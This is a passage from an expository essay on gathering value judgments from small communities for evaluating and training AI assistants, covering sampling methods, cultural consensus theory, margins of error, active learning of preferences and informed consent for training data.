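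Many projects instead find people through personal networks, which is fast, and people are more likely to trust a visitor whom a friend has introduced. Ousidhoum and colleagues found that researchers rely on these networks when platforms have no speakers, and some of Aya's volunteers came through them too. But one helpful person may introduce only cousins, colleagues and political allies. *Linked Ego Networks* (2012), a paper on sampling people who are hard to reach, warns of considerable selection bias when researchers rely on key informants or follow one introduction to the next. Starting with several people who don't know each other well would help, but nobody could calculate how much bias remained.

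### Referral chains

Respondent-driven sampling is meant to make that calculation possible. Public health researchers use it to study groups that no list covers, such as people who inject drugs. They start with a few participants and give each a limited number of coupons to pass on to others in the group. The researchers interview those who come forward and give them coupons of their own. Every participant also reports how many people in the group they know.

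People with many contacts have more chances to receive a coupon, so the sample will contain too many of them. Berchenko (2013), in *Modeling and Analyzing Respondent-Driven Sampling as a Counting Process*, explains that the usual correction weights each person by the inverse of their number of contacts. If person $i$ has $d_i$ contacts, the estimated approval rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\sum_{\text{approve}} 1/d_i}{\sum_{\text{everyone}} 1/d_i}$$

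Suppose four people judge the blunt reply to Mara. Two people with 20 contacts each approve of it, and two people with 5 contacts each disapprove. The raw approval rate is 50%. The weighted rate is

$$\frac{\frac{1}{20} + \frac{1}{20}}{\frac{1}{20} + \frac{1}{20} + \frac{1}{5} + \frac{1}{5}} = \frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.20$$

or 20%. The reasoning is that someone with 20 contacts was four times as likely to enter the sample as someone with 5. If the two kinds of people still turned up in equal numbers, there must be four times as many people with 5 contacts in the community.

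This conclusion depends on several assumptions that can easily fail in a small community. One is that a person's chance of selection is proportional to their number of contacts, which is roughly true only when the sample is a small part of the population. Suppose a village has 40 adults, half with 20 contacts and half with 5, who answer in the same way as the four people above. If the researcher interviews all 40, everyone has the same chance of selection, so the unweighted approval rate of 50% is correct, but the formula would still give 20%. *Improved Inference for Respondent-Driven Sampling Data with Application to HIV Prevalence Estimation* (2010) reports this kind of over-correction in simulations and proposes weights that account for population size.

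People also have to count their contacts accurately. If the two people who said 5 really had 10, the weighted approval rate would be 33%. Contacts have to be mutual too, and people have to choose among them in a way unrelated to the survey answers. *The Sensitivity of Respondent-driven Sampling Method* (Lu, Bengtsson and colleagues, 2010) found a large risk of bias in simulations when either condition failed. Everyone in a village may count the schoolteacher as a contact, but the teacher would give a coupon to only a few of them. Someone who hears that the study is about respect for elders may pass a coupon to a well-behaved nephew rather than to a niece who argues.

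Recruiting by referral also gives less precise results. *Linked Ego Networks* cites simulations in which the variance was typically five to ten times that of a simple random sample. At that rate, 100 people recruited by referral provide about as much information as 10 to 20 drawn at random. *Network Structure and Biased Variance Estimation in Respondent Driven Sampling* (2013) reports that the standard formulas understate this uncertainty. They rely on an assumption about the network that failed in all 215 school and university networks the paper examined.

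These problems make referral chains a poor choice for a village where somebody can list everyone by name. The chains are more useful for emigrants scattered across a large city, provided the emigrants know each other.

### Leaders and organisations

Whatever the method, researchers often speak first with a chief, a council or a local organisation. Hirmer and colleagues advise approaching leaders in the customary way before speaking to anyone else. This shows respect, explains what the visitors are doing and helps people trust them. The advice comes from published work and from years of field experience, mostly in sub-Saharan Africa, not from a comparison of projects that followed it with projects that didn't.

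There are also good reasons to give recognised representatives a say in the work. A consultant whom neighbours might accuse of selling secrets is safer if a council has publicly supported the project. Members can complain to a council or replace it, but they have no such control over an individual whom a researcher happened to pick. Representatives may also know about old quarrels that make a harmless-looking question dangerous. (Whether they can give permission on behalf of the whole group is a separate question.)

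Leaders can be especially useful sources of data on norms. Someone who settles disputes over land knows which rules people appeal to and what happens to those who break them. A random sample of adults might not include anyone with that experience.

Organisations can contribute knowledge that individual annotators lack. For *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) consulted five Indian civil-society organisations about what a test of healthcare chatbots should cover. Many such organisations work directly with poor and rural people and can turn their concerns into questions that a technical team can use. They also tend to stay in touch with people after a research project ends, though they rarely have the money or staff for long evaluations.

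But a representative's account comes from only one person or organisation. An elder has an interest in saying that nobody may contradict elders. An organisation that passes on people's concerns chooses which ones to include and how to word them, and it may favour the problems it is funded to solve.

Official spokespeople may also disagree with the people they represent. In Wilamowice, young people have been reviving the local language and identity, and some residents admire their work. But many local activists and politicians call it dangerous to bring back an identity that isn't Polish. A researcher who spoke only to the politicians would have heard that the town opposed what many of its young people were doing.

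Even when everyone is invited, some people will say little. Hirmer and colleagues report that women in Uganda may be less willing to give opinions in front of men. They suggest that researchers may need to keep close relatives, officials and village leaders out of group discussions and consult them separately. They also recommend combining individual interviews with women's, men's and mixed groups.

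Separate groups don't protect everyone. A women's group may include a mother-in-law, and young women may let her do the talking. People who speak a less respected form of the language may also keep quiet. Flores Farfán and Olko write that some speakers of northern Māori varieties in New Zealand mock the southern ones. Someone who expects to be mocked for an accent is unlikely to volunteer an unpopular opinion. In a close-knit village, people who privately reject a custom may speak freely only when alone with an interviewer they trust.

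Some customs make private interviews difficult, such as a rule that a senior relative must be present. Hirmer and colleagues advise respecting these customs. A project that does so should not present the answers as private opinions.

A reasonable compromise is to ask leaders for introductions and for their own account of local norms, but not to let them choose the other participants. Drawing names by lot can also help. If a leader asks why the researcher is talking to a well-known critic, the researcher can truthfully say that the critic was chosen by lot. If the leaders won't accept this arrangement, the researcher may have to abandon the project. Grinevald argues that it is sometimes better to do no fieldwork, particularly where the work would leave a community worse off.

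### Do local annotators judge differently?

Researchers could try to avoid these difficulties by hiring people elsewhere who know something about the community. The best evidence on what this changes comes from *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Hall, Bell and colleagues, 2024), which collected more than 65,000 image annotations from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia, with 15 to 25 annotators in each region. The images showed six kinds of everyday object, such as cars, cooking pots and shopfronts. Some were real photographs from the three regions, and two AI systems generated the rest.

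In one task, annotators chose the regions where the object or background in an image might be found. One person from each region judged every image. People from the region where a real photograph was taken were more likely than outsiders to recognise it as typical. They often accepted ordinary things with no obvious local features, such as a plain bag.

The results for generated images were more mixed, but outsiders tended to accept stereotypes more readily. They were more likely to consider simple cooking pots typical of Southeast Asia, and meat and potatoes typical of Europe. Many of the African and Southeast Asian scenes that only outsiders found typical were rural, with basic infrastructure. In a follow-up survey, a respondent in Southeast Asia looked for European places that were "classy or elegant", while one in Europe wrote that African "houses were not developed".

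Hamna and colleagues cite this study as a reason to involve local people, who they say can give more accurate assessments. Hall and colleagues' original conclusion is more cautious. They recommend using both groups, because comparing their answers can reveal stereotypes in the images. They also recommend several annotators per region, because people from the same region sometimes disagreed even about real photographs, for example about whether an object was a cooking pot.

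The study doesn't show that living in a region makes someone a good judge of a particular community's values. "Africa" covers more than 2,000 language communities, and an annotator in a capital city may know little about a fishing village in the same country. An answer about what a typical shopfront looks like is also easier to check than a judgment about whether a niece behaved well. Still, if outsiders rely on stereotypes for cooking pots, a project should at least test whether they do the same for family duties. It could ask both groups what people in the village would expect and compare their answers.

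### What a dataset should disclose

A dataset's users can't judge any of this unless its makers describe the participants. Hamna and colleagues, for example, report that 15 paid workers wrote health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam and rated chatbots' answers. The workers were aged 19 to 36, and 11 were women. All but one had a university-level education, and all used chatbots regularly. From this description, a developer can tell that the ratings contain no direct evidence about how a 70-year-old who has never used a chatbot would react.

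For value judgments from a small community, age, gender and education aren't enough. The description should also cover:

- how the project defined the community, and whether it included emigrants and people who don't speak the language;
- what participants could understand and say, and which language they answered in;
- how the project found them, who introduced them, and how many people refused;
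- how many belonged to the same family or organisation;
- whether each answer was a personal preference or an account of local norms, and who else was present;
- which groups the project tried to reach but couldn't.

Meakins and colleagues advise linguists to record which speaker supplied each judgment, along with that person's language background. When the judgments are about values, such records let later users check whether an apparent norm came from six households or from one.

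Publishing all these details could expose the participants. Hirmer and colleagues recommend removing the names of people, places and tribes from the data, but a dataset about a named community still identifies that community. If only nine people took part, a neighbour could recognise "a retired teacher in her seventies" and read what she said about her brother's inheritance. The project could publish totals and broad age groups, and restrict access to the records that link each answer to a person.

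## How many people are enough?

Whether six consultants are enough to judge Mara's story depends on what the developer wants to know. Six could be plenty to learn what the village expects of a niece, if the villagers largely agree, but they are far too few to measure how many villagers take her side. The developer would need a different number of people to hear the range of views, and a different number again to train a reward model.

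### Hearing the range of views

A developer who only wants to know which views exist needs to hear each one once. If a share $p$ of the adults hold a view, the chance that at least one of $n$ randomly chosen people holds it is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A researcher needs 14 people for a 95% chance of including someone who holds a view shared by one adult in five. The number rises to 29 for a view held by one in ten, and to 59 for one held by one in twenty. That person also has to be willing to express the view, so it helps to ask everyone what somebody who disagreed with them might say.

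Anthropologists often start with free listing, in which people name everything they can think of in a category. *Cultural Consensus Modeling to Understand South African Adolescent Girls' Attitudes* describes a study that began by asking for lists of ways to prevent pregnancy, reasons for choosing a particular method, and ways to prevent HIV and other infections. The researchers merged the answers into master lists, then tested how much participants agreed about the items. A project about chatbots could ask villagers to list things the assistant might say to Mara. Later comparisons could then include their suggestions alongside a model's replies.

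### Finding a shared norm without an answer key

Listing shows what people might say, but not which answer the community regards as correct. If there is a shared answer, cultural consensus theory can estimate it from a small number of people. Romney, Weller and Batchelder developed the theory in *Culture as Consensus* (1986) for anthropologists who don't know the right answers or which of the people they interview know them.

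Suppose Ana and Tomas mark a list of statements true or false, such as "People here think a niece may correct her uncle in front of neighbours." The theory assumes that the village has one shared answer to each. Cultural competence, written $D$, is the probability that a person knows this answer without guessing. Someone who doesn't know it guesses, and is right half the time, so the probability of a correct answer is

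$$D + \frac{1-D}{2}$$

The researcher can't count correct answers, but can count how often Ana and Tomas agree. They agree if both know the answer, if one knows it and the other guesses correctly, or if neither knows it and they happen to guess alike. With competences $D_A$ and $D_T$, these probabilities add up to

$$P(\text{agree}) = D_A D_T + \frac{1 - D_A D_T}{2}$$

Rearranging the formula removes the agreement that comes from guessing:

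$$D_A D_T = 2P(\text{agree}) - 1$$

If Ana and Tomas agree on 75% of the statements, the product of their competences is 0.5. Each might have a competence of about 0.71, or one might know everything and the other only half. Adding a third person makes it possible to work out each person's competence, because three people form three pairs, which give three equations for the three unknowns.

Romney and colleagues tested the method on 40 general-knowledge questions, where they could check the results. Student 2 agreed with Student 5 on 27 questions and with Student 9 on 25, while Students 5 and 9 agreed on 34. After the correction for guessing, the three products are 0.35, 0.25 and 0.70. Student 2's competence is therefore

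$$D_2 = \sqrt{\frac{0.35 \times 0.25}{0.70}} \approx 0.35$$

The same calculation gives 0.99 for Student 5 and 0.71 for Student 9. Adding a fourth student gives six equations for four unknowns, which usually have no exact solution, so a computer finds the competences that fit best.

| Student | Competence estimated from agreement among the four | Competence calculated from the real answers |
|---|---|---|
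| 2 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 29 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

The next step is to estimate the answers by a weighted vote. Each person's vote counts for

$$\ln \frac{1+D}{1-D}$$

Each student's vote is weighted by the logarithm of the odds that the student is right. Student 5's vote counts for about 2.9 and Student 29's for about 0.2. When Student 5 disagreed with the other three, the weighted vote was almost tied.

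The four students' votes produced the correct answer to 37 of the 40 questions, including all 28 on which the calculated confidence was at least 99%. With all 41 students who took the test, the method got only one question wrong, because most of them mistakenly believed that an actor called Burton had played Spartacus. The method can find only what people agree on. That is less of a problem for norms, which exist because people share them, but a whole village can still be wrong about what its members privately think.

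### Five people, nine people or seventeen

Suppose everyone in a village has a competence of 0.5, so each person gives the shared answer 75% of the time. The probability that a simple majority of five people is right is

$$10(0.75)^3(0.25)^2 + 5(0.75)^4(0.25) + (0.75)^5 \approx 0.90$$

If nine people judge independently and each has a 75% chance of being right, their majority answer is right 95% of the time. But the researcher doesn't know which answers are wrong, and some votes are stronger evidence than others. Each additional vote in the majority's lead triples the odds that its answer is right, so a five-to-four vote gives odds of only 3 to 1, while a seven-to-two vote gives 243 to 1.

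Romney and colleagues therefore count an answer as settled only when it reaches a chosen level of confidence. Their table gives the smallest number of people needed to settle a given share of true-false questions. These are the main rows for three levels of average competence:

| Confidence in each settled answer | Share of questions settled | Competence 0.5 | Competence 0.6 | Competence 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
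| 90% | 80% | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 95% | 17 | 10 | 6 |
| 90% | 99% | 25 | 16 | 10 |
| 95% | 80% | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| 95% | 95% | 17 | 11 | 6 |
| 95% | 99% | 29 | 19 | 10 |
| 99% | 80% | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 99% | 95% | 23 | 14 | 9 |
| 99% | 99% | over 30 | 20 | 13 |
| 99.9% | 80% | 19 | 11 | 7 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 29 | 17 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 99% | over 30 | 23 | 16 |

At a competence of 0.5, nine people would leave about a fifth of the questions unsettled at 95% confidence, and 17 would leave about a twentieth. At a competence of 0.7, six people would do as well as 17 at 0.5.

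The numbers are minimums, and Romney and colleagues offer them as a rough guide. They are calculated as if the researcher already knew the average competence, but in practice the researcher has to estimate it from the same few people's answers. Estimating it also takes a fair number of questions. If two people answer 40 questions and agree on 27, their corrected agreement is 0.35, but it could easily have been 0.2 or 0.5 with a different set of 40 similar questions. Later practice is more cautious. Schuster, Brewis and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring community norms around women's empowerment in the West Bank*, cite a minimum of 20 people per cultural group and 20 questions per topic.

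Psychological tests usually need far more people. Romney and colleagues mention a recommendation of 300 to 1,000, and defend their own small numbers partly on the ground that the theory makes very strict assumptions:

- There is one answer key for everybody. If half the village thinks a niece may correct her uncle and half thinks she may not, there is no shared answer to find.
- People answer independently, so they agree only because they know the same answers or happen to guess alike. Six cousins who discussed the questions over breakfast don't count as six people.
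- The questions are comparable, which means that they concern one topic and are about equally hard. In simulations, the method still worked when difficulty varied quite a lot, but a single question that doesn't belong with the rest can get a misleading answer.

The basic version also assumes that people who guess are equally likely to say "true" or "false". Two people who say "true" to everything out of politeness would agree perfectly and so look very knowledgeable. Romney and colleagues describe a different measure of agreement that this habit doesn't affect.

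The theory suits data about norms but not data about preferences, because the village has no shared answer to what Ana herself would rather do. Romney and colleagues say that preferences need other models.

### Testing for a single answer key

Researchers can test the assumption that everyone shares one answer key. If it holds, each entry in the table of corrected agreements between people is the product of the two people's competences. An eigenvalue measures how much of the table one such pattern explains. The first eigenvalue belongs to the pattern that explains the most, and the second to the best pattern in what remains. By convention, researchers accept a single key if the first is at least three times the second. They also check that average competence is reasonably high and that few people have negative scores, which would mean that they tend to give the opposite of the group's answer.

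Romney and colleagues found that people in one Guatemalan town clearly shared a set of answers about which diseases are contagious, but not about which need hot or cold medicines. When 24 people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and not contagious, the first pattern in their answers explained 69% of the variation and the second 8%, and average competence was 0.82. When 23 people said which diseases needed hot or cold medicines, the two patterns explained 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative competence scores, even though many writers had described ideas about hot and cold medicines as part of Latin American culture.

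In the West Bank study, Schuster and colleagues wanted to check a development project's assumptions about a contested subject, women's empowerment and violence against women. They began with 121 statements and used meetings, interviews and 44 pilot surveys to cut these to 60. Interviewers then approached people on the street, in shops and in other public places, and asked them to agree or disagree with each statement. The analysis covered 392 people, 195 of them men.

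The researchers found no shared model for the whole sample. They did find shared models among women and in some other groups, but none among men as a whole or in any subgroup of men they tested. These are some of the results:

| Group | First eigenvalue divided by second | Average competence |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.4 | 0.32 |
| All women | 3.02 | 0.37 |
| Residents of villages | 3.12 | 0.36 |
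| Residents of Nablus | 3.29 | 0.43 |
| Women in refugee camps | 3.62 | 0.28 |
| Residents of East Jerusalem | 3.69 | 0.41 |

Women as a group only just pass the test, and no group reaches the average competence of 0.5 that Schuster and colleagues treat as moderate agreement. Romney and colleagues doubt that the theory applies when the average correlation between people's answers falls much below 0.3. This correlation is roughly the square of average competence, so it is about 0.14 for the women, close to the 0.13 for hot and cold medicines in Guatemala. The researchers also tested many groups against one cut-off, so a few could have passed by chance. The evidence against a general consensus is therefore stronger than the evidence for a consensus among women.

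Some of the disagreement may come from the statements themselves. "Women get better alimony by accessing formal family court than the tribal system" is a factual claim, while "Women deserve equal custody of children after divorce" is a moral one. Someone who knows what her neighbours expect could still respond to the custody statement with her own opinion.

The answers were still useful. Women in the sample tended to say that women don't always receive their fair share of an inheritance, and don't ask for it because they want to avoid violence from their families. An assistant that simply told a woman like Mara to claim her half could put her in danger.

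If the men had shared an answer, 195 interviews would have been enough to find it, so more interviews would not have produced one. Schuster and colleagues suggest that where norms are changing quickly, discovering that people disagree may matter more than estimating an average view.

*Social learning is critical to breastfeeding success* (Scelza, 2025) reports a very different result on a more settled subject. In that study, 127 Himba women in rural Namibia judged 21 statements about feeding babies and the weeks after birth. The statements came from 14 years of fieldwork and were about general beliefs, not personal opinions. The analysis found a single shared model, and on 17 of the statements, at least 60% of the women gave the same answer.

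Yet 57% agreed both that breastfeeding is instinctual and doesn't need to be learned, and that women need to learn to do it properly. One woman explained, "It's instinctual, but you need help." Mothers stay with daughters who have just given birth and wake them at night to feed the baby, so learning may not feel separate from instinct. A developer who saw only the answer key would have found two contradictory rules.

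### Aunger's criticism

A single pattern in people's answers may not reflect their community's beliefs. Aunger (1999), in *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus*, tested this with interview data on the foods avoided by 450 people from several ethnic groups in the Ituri Forest, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Aunger repeatedly changed the sample, for example by leaving out the youngest people, and also changed which questions were included and how the answers were coded.

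Each change produced a significantly different set of "shared" beliefs. Random samples of different sizes from one ethnic group differed almost as much as samples from different groups. People's competence scores also depended on whom the analysis grouped them with, and people with more schooling or a recognised role as keepers of tradition didn't score highest.

Aunger also argues that agreement and culture are not the same. In one study, Americans who classified foods as "hot" or "cold" agreed with each other as much as people who had grown up with such a system. The Americans seem to have worked out similar answers from what they knew about spices and cooking. People in Latin America do learn ideas about hot and cold from each other, but they often disagree about them.

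The second objection matters less to a developer who wants to know what people expect, wherever they got the idea. The first is more serious. Aunger admits that some of the changes broke with normal practice, and referees objected to them. But a small project makes similar choices whenever it decides whom to invite and what to ask. It can at least repeat the analysis leaving out each person in turn, and then each group of related questions. If the answer about correcting uncles changes when one talkative family is left out, the project shouldn't call it the village's norm.

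Some researchers now use additional tests. *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati*, a 2026 field study, keeps the three-to-one rule but also measures how far each pair of people's predicted agreement differs from their actual agreement. This can reveal a poor fit that a single ratio might hide, but it doesn't show whether another sample would have given the same answers.

### Several answer keys

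When a community has two sets of norms, a researcher can try to estimate both. Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, describe a model for answers on a continuous scale that allows any number of answer keys. Each person follows one key throughout. Their answer to a question is the key's value plus a random error, which is larger for harder questions and smaller for more competent people. The model also allows for people who use only the ends of the scale or who mark everything a little high. Kloft, Siepe and Heck (2025), in *The Interval Consensus Model*, extend the theory to cases where the shared answer is a range. This could suit a question like how long a niece should wait after a funeral before she mentions the land.

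Models that allow more than one answer key need more people, because researchers must estimate each key from the people who follow it. If a village of equally competent people divides evenly between two keys, a researcher needs about twice as many participants, plus enough questions to tell the two groups apart. The models also assume that each person follows one key, which can be wrong when someone sides with the elders about land and with the young about marriage.

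Standard consensus models also treat every question separately, so the number of questions grows with the number of beliefs. Gürkan and Suchow instead use numerical representations from existing neural networks to predict the shared answer to a question from answers to similar ones. They report good predictions even from sparse data, on subjects such as leadership, humour and healthy food. A community may benefit less if the networks represent its ideas poorly.

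AI researchers have begun to use consensus theory to examine language models, though Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, describe its use in AI as limited. They compared World Values Survey answers from people in ten countries with answers from ten models, each prompted in six ways. On corruption, the models' shared answers matched people's on at least 80% of questions on average, but the models agreed with each other more closely than people did. A project that added such answers to those of six villagers would appear to have a stronger consensus without any more independent evidence.

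### Measuring a division of opinion

How much a few votes can establish depends on whether the community has a shared answer. Suppose seven of nine villagers say the assistant should not contradict Mara's uncle in public. If the village has a shared answer and everyone's competence is 0.5, the odds are 243 to 1 that the seven are right about it. If there is no shared answer and the nine are a random sample of people with different opinions, the true share of villagers who would say the same could be anywhere from about 40% to 97%.

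Measuring how opinion divides takes a larger sample. If a researcher draws $n$ people at random from a community of $N$, and a share $p$ of them approve of a reply, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

The last factor is the finite-population correction. It shrinks the margin because a sample from a small community leaves fewer people unasked. For 60 people out of 300 adults and an even split, the margin is

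$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{60}} \sqrt{\frac{240}{299}} \approx 0.113$$

or about 11 percentage points. The true approval rate is probably between 39% and 61%, so the researcher can't say which side has the majority. Without the correction, the margin would be about 13 points. Interviewing a fifth of the village therefore gains only about a point and a half over interviewing 60 people from a large country.

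The researcher would need 169 of the 300 adults to reduce the margin of error to five points, compared with 385 people in a country of millions. It might be simpler to invite all 300.

Estimates for subgroups are even less precise. If half the village and half the sample are women, the margin of error is about 16 points for women alone and about 23 points for the difference between women and men. A sample of 60 will therefore show a difference between the two groups only if it is large.

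Asking each person more questions doesn't make up for a small sample. Ten judgments from each of 60 people show much more about those 60, but they aren't equivalent to sampling 600 people. The margin of error also accounts only for chance in who is sampled, not for bias from recruiting through friends or leaders, or for answers that people would have changed the next day.

### Choosing which judgments to collect

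No simple formula gives the number of people a reward model needs, because the model has to predict choices between answers that nobody has compared before. The number depends on how varied the prompts are, how much people disagree, and what the model has already learned. But a project can get more from each judgment by choosing carefully which ones to collect.

The Bradley-Terry model turns scores into choice probabilities. In this model, the information that one comparison gives about the difference between two answers' scores is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that a person chooses the first answer. This is 0.25 when people are evenly split and 0.09 when nine in ten would choose the same answer, so a project would need nearly three times as many comparisons of the second kind to measure the difference equally well.

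Item response theory applies similar reasoning to tests. It was developed for people taking exams, but AI researchers use it with language models as the test-takers. In a common version, the probability that a model with ability $\theta$ answers a question correctly is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. A question reveals most about a model that has about an even chance of getting it right. If every model passes or every model fails, the question doesn't help to rank them.

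*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) divides the procedure into two phases. In calibration, many models answer all the questions, and researchers estimate each question's difficulty and sharpness. In adaptive testing, a new model answers only some of the questions. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) gives an example in which every model starts with the same ten questions. The program then estimates the model's ability, picks the remaining question that would reveal the most about a model at that level, and updates the estimate after each answer.

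For a small community, the saving comes when people have to mark the models' answers by hand. Marivate sees this as a way to use scarce annotators where their judgments are most informative, but warns that calibration needs an initial pool of annotations, which the languages with the fewest resources may not have. If 50 models each answered 500 questions, speakers would have to mark 25,000 answers before saving any time. Multiple-choice questions would avoid most of this work, because a computer can mark them once people have agreed on the answers. Calibration also needs many test-takers. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) mentions that the metabench project used more than 5,000 records of model performance.

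Choosing questions only because they rank models well could also remove the question that the community considers most important. If every model answers Mara's question with advice that would shame her family, the question doesn't separate good models from bad ones, and the procedure might drop it.

Active learning chooses questions while the data are still being collected. A program trains a reward model on a few judgments, selects the comparisons that would be most informative, asks people to judge those, and trains the model again. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) paired answers to gain as much information as possible, using a system like a Swiss tournament, where players usually meet others with similar records. When the annotation budget was small, this worked significantly better than the other methods they tried, including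 random pairing.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) obtained similar or better results with as little as one-sixth of the data ordinary methods used. Their two new methods favoured pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, because earlier work had found such pairs useful for training a language model. This is almost the opposite of choosing the most closely matched pairs, so the best pairs for estimating scores may not be the best for training the final model.

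Active selection doesn't guarantee these savings. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested it on simulated movement tasks. The paper's method usually matched or beat the others when a computer supplied perfectly consistent preferences, but it did much worse on two tasks. With preferences from several crowdworkers, no method did better with active selection than with random selection.

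Disagreement is likely to cause difficulty, because a program that selects uncertain comparisons can't easily distinguish one it has too little data on from one that divides the village. It may use much of a small budget asking again about Mara's uncle, even though the answers will stay close to evenly split however many people reply.

Active learning also depends on the reward model it starts with. Suppose that model was trained on judgments from speakers of a large language and predicts with high confidence that the blunt reply to Mara is better. A program that selects only uncertain cases will never show that pair to anyone in the village, so nobody there can correct the model. The project can guard against this by choosing the first comparisons at random and continuing to choose some at random after the program takes over.

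## What does informed consent require?

Even a project that needs few judgments must get informed consent from everyone who gives one. This means that people agree freely and know what they are agreeing to. *Informed consent among analog people in a digital world* (Robinson, 2009) lists what a linguist has to explain to satisfy an American ethics board: the purpose of the research, what it involves and how long it takes, its risks and benefits, how far answers will stay confidential, whom to contact, and that nobody has to take part. A project that trains a language model has to explain more, some of which is hard to picture.

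### What Ana would need to know

Suppose the linguist wants to use Ana's judgments about Mara's uncle as training data, and Ana has never used a chatbot. She needs to know that the assistant is a program trained on a huge amount of writing, and that no person at the other end decides what to tell Mara. She also needs to know that her answers may change what the program tells strangers in places she has never heard of. The linguist should say which companies could make money from this, as far as anyone knows. (What contributors should get in return is a separate question.)

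Withdrawal is harder to explain because its effect depends on when it happens. If Ana changes her mind before training, the project can delete her answers so they never affect the model. Training adjusts a vast number of numerical settings inside the model to fit everyone's answers together, so hers aren't stored in any single place. Deleting her record after training keeps it out of later training but leaves the existing model unchanged. To be sure of removing its effect, the developer would have to return to a version of the model from before it was trained on her answers and retrain it without them.

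Robinson recommends using analogies to explain unfamiliar ideas. The linguist might compare training to salting a shared pot of stew. Ana can stop adding salt at any time, but nobody can remove the salt that has already dissolved.

A project should promise contributors only what it can deliver. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) describes a platform whose contributors agree to dataset creation, model training and open-source distribution, and may revoke their consent. But the lab can't recall copies that other people have downloaded, or change the models those people have trained. Contributors who are told only that they can revoke consent may expect the lab to do both.

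Nobody can list all the risks in advance. Thieberger and Musgrave (2007) point out in *Documentary linguistics and ethical issues* that researchers can't foresee how people will use recordings decades later. In one of their examples, a speaker's descendants treat a harmless-looking story as evidence in a land dispute. People could easily use Ana's remarks about who should get a father's field in the same way.

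### Can people agree to something they have never seen?

Robinson spent a year in the northern Philippines with the Dupaningan Agta, hunter-gatherers whose language has about 1,400 speakers in some 35 scattered communities. Most could not read. They sometimes used mobile phones but had no experience of the internet. She told them she was writing a dictionary, because few would have known what a grammar was, and asked each person if she could "share the recording with my companions". They always agreed, usually without much interest in the question. She didn't mention the internet or an archive, and later thought she probably should have.

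Robinson considers whether the Agta could consent to having their stories put online, and quotes another linguist, Claire Bowern, who holds that people who have never used the internet can't give informed consent to this. Linguists have tended to be cautious and keep such material offline. Robinson objects that this also makes the decision for the speakers. The Agta were pleased that others would learn about their language. A linguist who withholds the stories because the Agta lack experience of the internet overrides that wish, and Robinson considers this just as paternalistic as assuming that they would agree if they understood.

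Robinson argues that people can give consent without fully understanding what they are agreeing to. Patients in Western hospitals often don't fully understand the treatment they have accepted, but if full understanding were required, most adults might lose the right to decide. Linguists also readily write grammars with the help of people who don't know what a relative clause is. Robinson concludes that researchers must explain as well as they can, keep asking as the work goes on, and respect the answer even if they doubt that it was fully informed. She suggests asking whether each recording may be seen by nobody, only the speaker, part or all of the community, the researcher's colleagues, or everyone. If people answer "everyone", she sees no problem with putting the recording on the internet.

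But wrongly withholding a recording is a much easier mistake to correct than wrongly publishing it. The speaker can still have a withheld recording released next year, but once it is published, others may copy it and nobody can retrieve every copy. Training a model is similarly hard to undo. The comparison with grammar is also weak, because not knowing what a relative clause is rarely keeps a speaker from seeing a danger. Someone who answers "everyone" may be thinking of everyone she could meet, not of an official or an opponent in a land case. The Agta were also an easy case, because Robinson never came across a taboo on any part of their language, and she limits her argument to groups with few such restrictions.

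Robinson could answer that the linguist may never return, and that an old speaker who wanted strangers to hear her may die during the wait. These risks are a good reason to set a date for asking again, but they don't justify skipping the wait. Value judgments can embarrass a family in ways that a word list can't, so a project should put off anything irreversible until people have seen what the system does. If they still say yes, Robinson is right that the researcher shouldn't overrule them.

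### Asking at each stage

Much of the practical advice is about paperwork. Hirmer and colleagues recommend asking for consent aloud, in familiar words, and recording it on audio or video, because people may be suspicious of anyone who asks for a signature. They think it makes no sense to tell villagers without electricity about a password-protected computer. Robinson prefers a checklist to a script, since reading a text aloud can make it harder to follow. The University of Edinburgh's *Informed Consent in Ethnographic Research* also puts the quality of consent above its format in its guidance for linguists. A recording of Ana agreeing identifies her, so the project should store it separately from her answers.

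A demonstration should be easier to follow than a description. Robinson passes on a colleague's suggestion to bring a laptop with a mock-up of the web page where the material will appear. A chatbot project could let Ana ask the assistant Mara's question, then show her the same assistant answering someone in another country.

The linguist also has to find out what Ana understood. Asking her "Do you understand?" is a poor way to do this. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues, 2025) notes that Indigenous people have been known to say yes to non-Indigenous people without fully understanding the question. It would be better to ask Ana to explain the project to a friend and listen for what she leaves out.

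Robinson also points out that agreeing to publication at the start, when nobody knows what the material will contain, is very different from agreeing once it exists. Ana may be happy for the world to read her views on greetings but not her views on her in-laws. This is a reason to ask for separate permissions. *RedVox*, a safety test for speech models, had between 8 and 18 volunteers for each of five European languages. According to *RedVox* (2026), they consented to taking part and to the release of their data separately, and could opt out of either at any time. With Ana, the linguist might ask for four permissions:

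| When | What Ana sees or hears | What she may permit | If she withdraws later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first session | The assistant at work, and who is funding the project | Questions and recording | The project deletes her answers |
| After the last session | Her own answers | Use in a private set of test questions | The project drops her answers from later tests |
| Before training | The comparison with the stew, and the date training starts | Training of a named model | Her answers stay out of later models, but not this one |
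| Before publication | The exact records that others would see | Release to anyone | The project stops sharing them, but others keep their copies |

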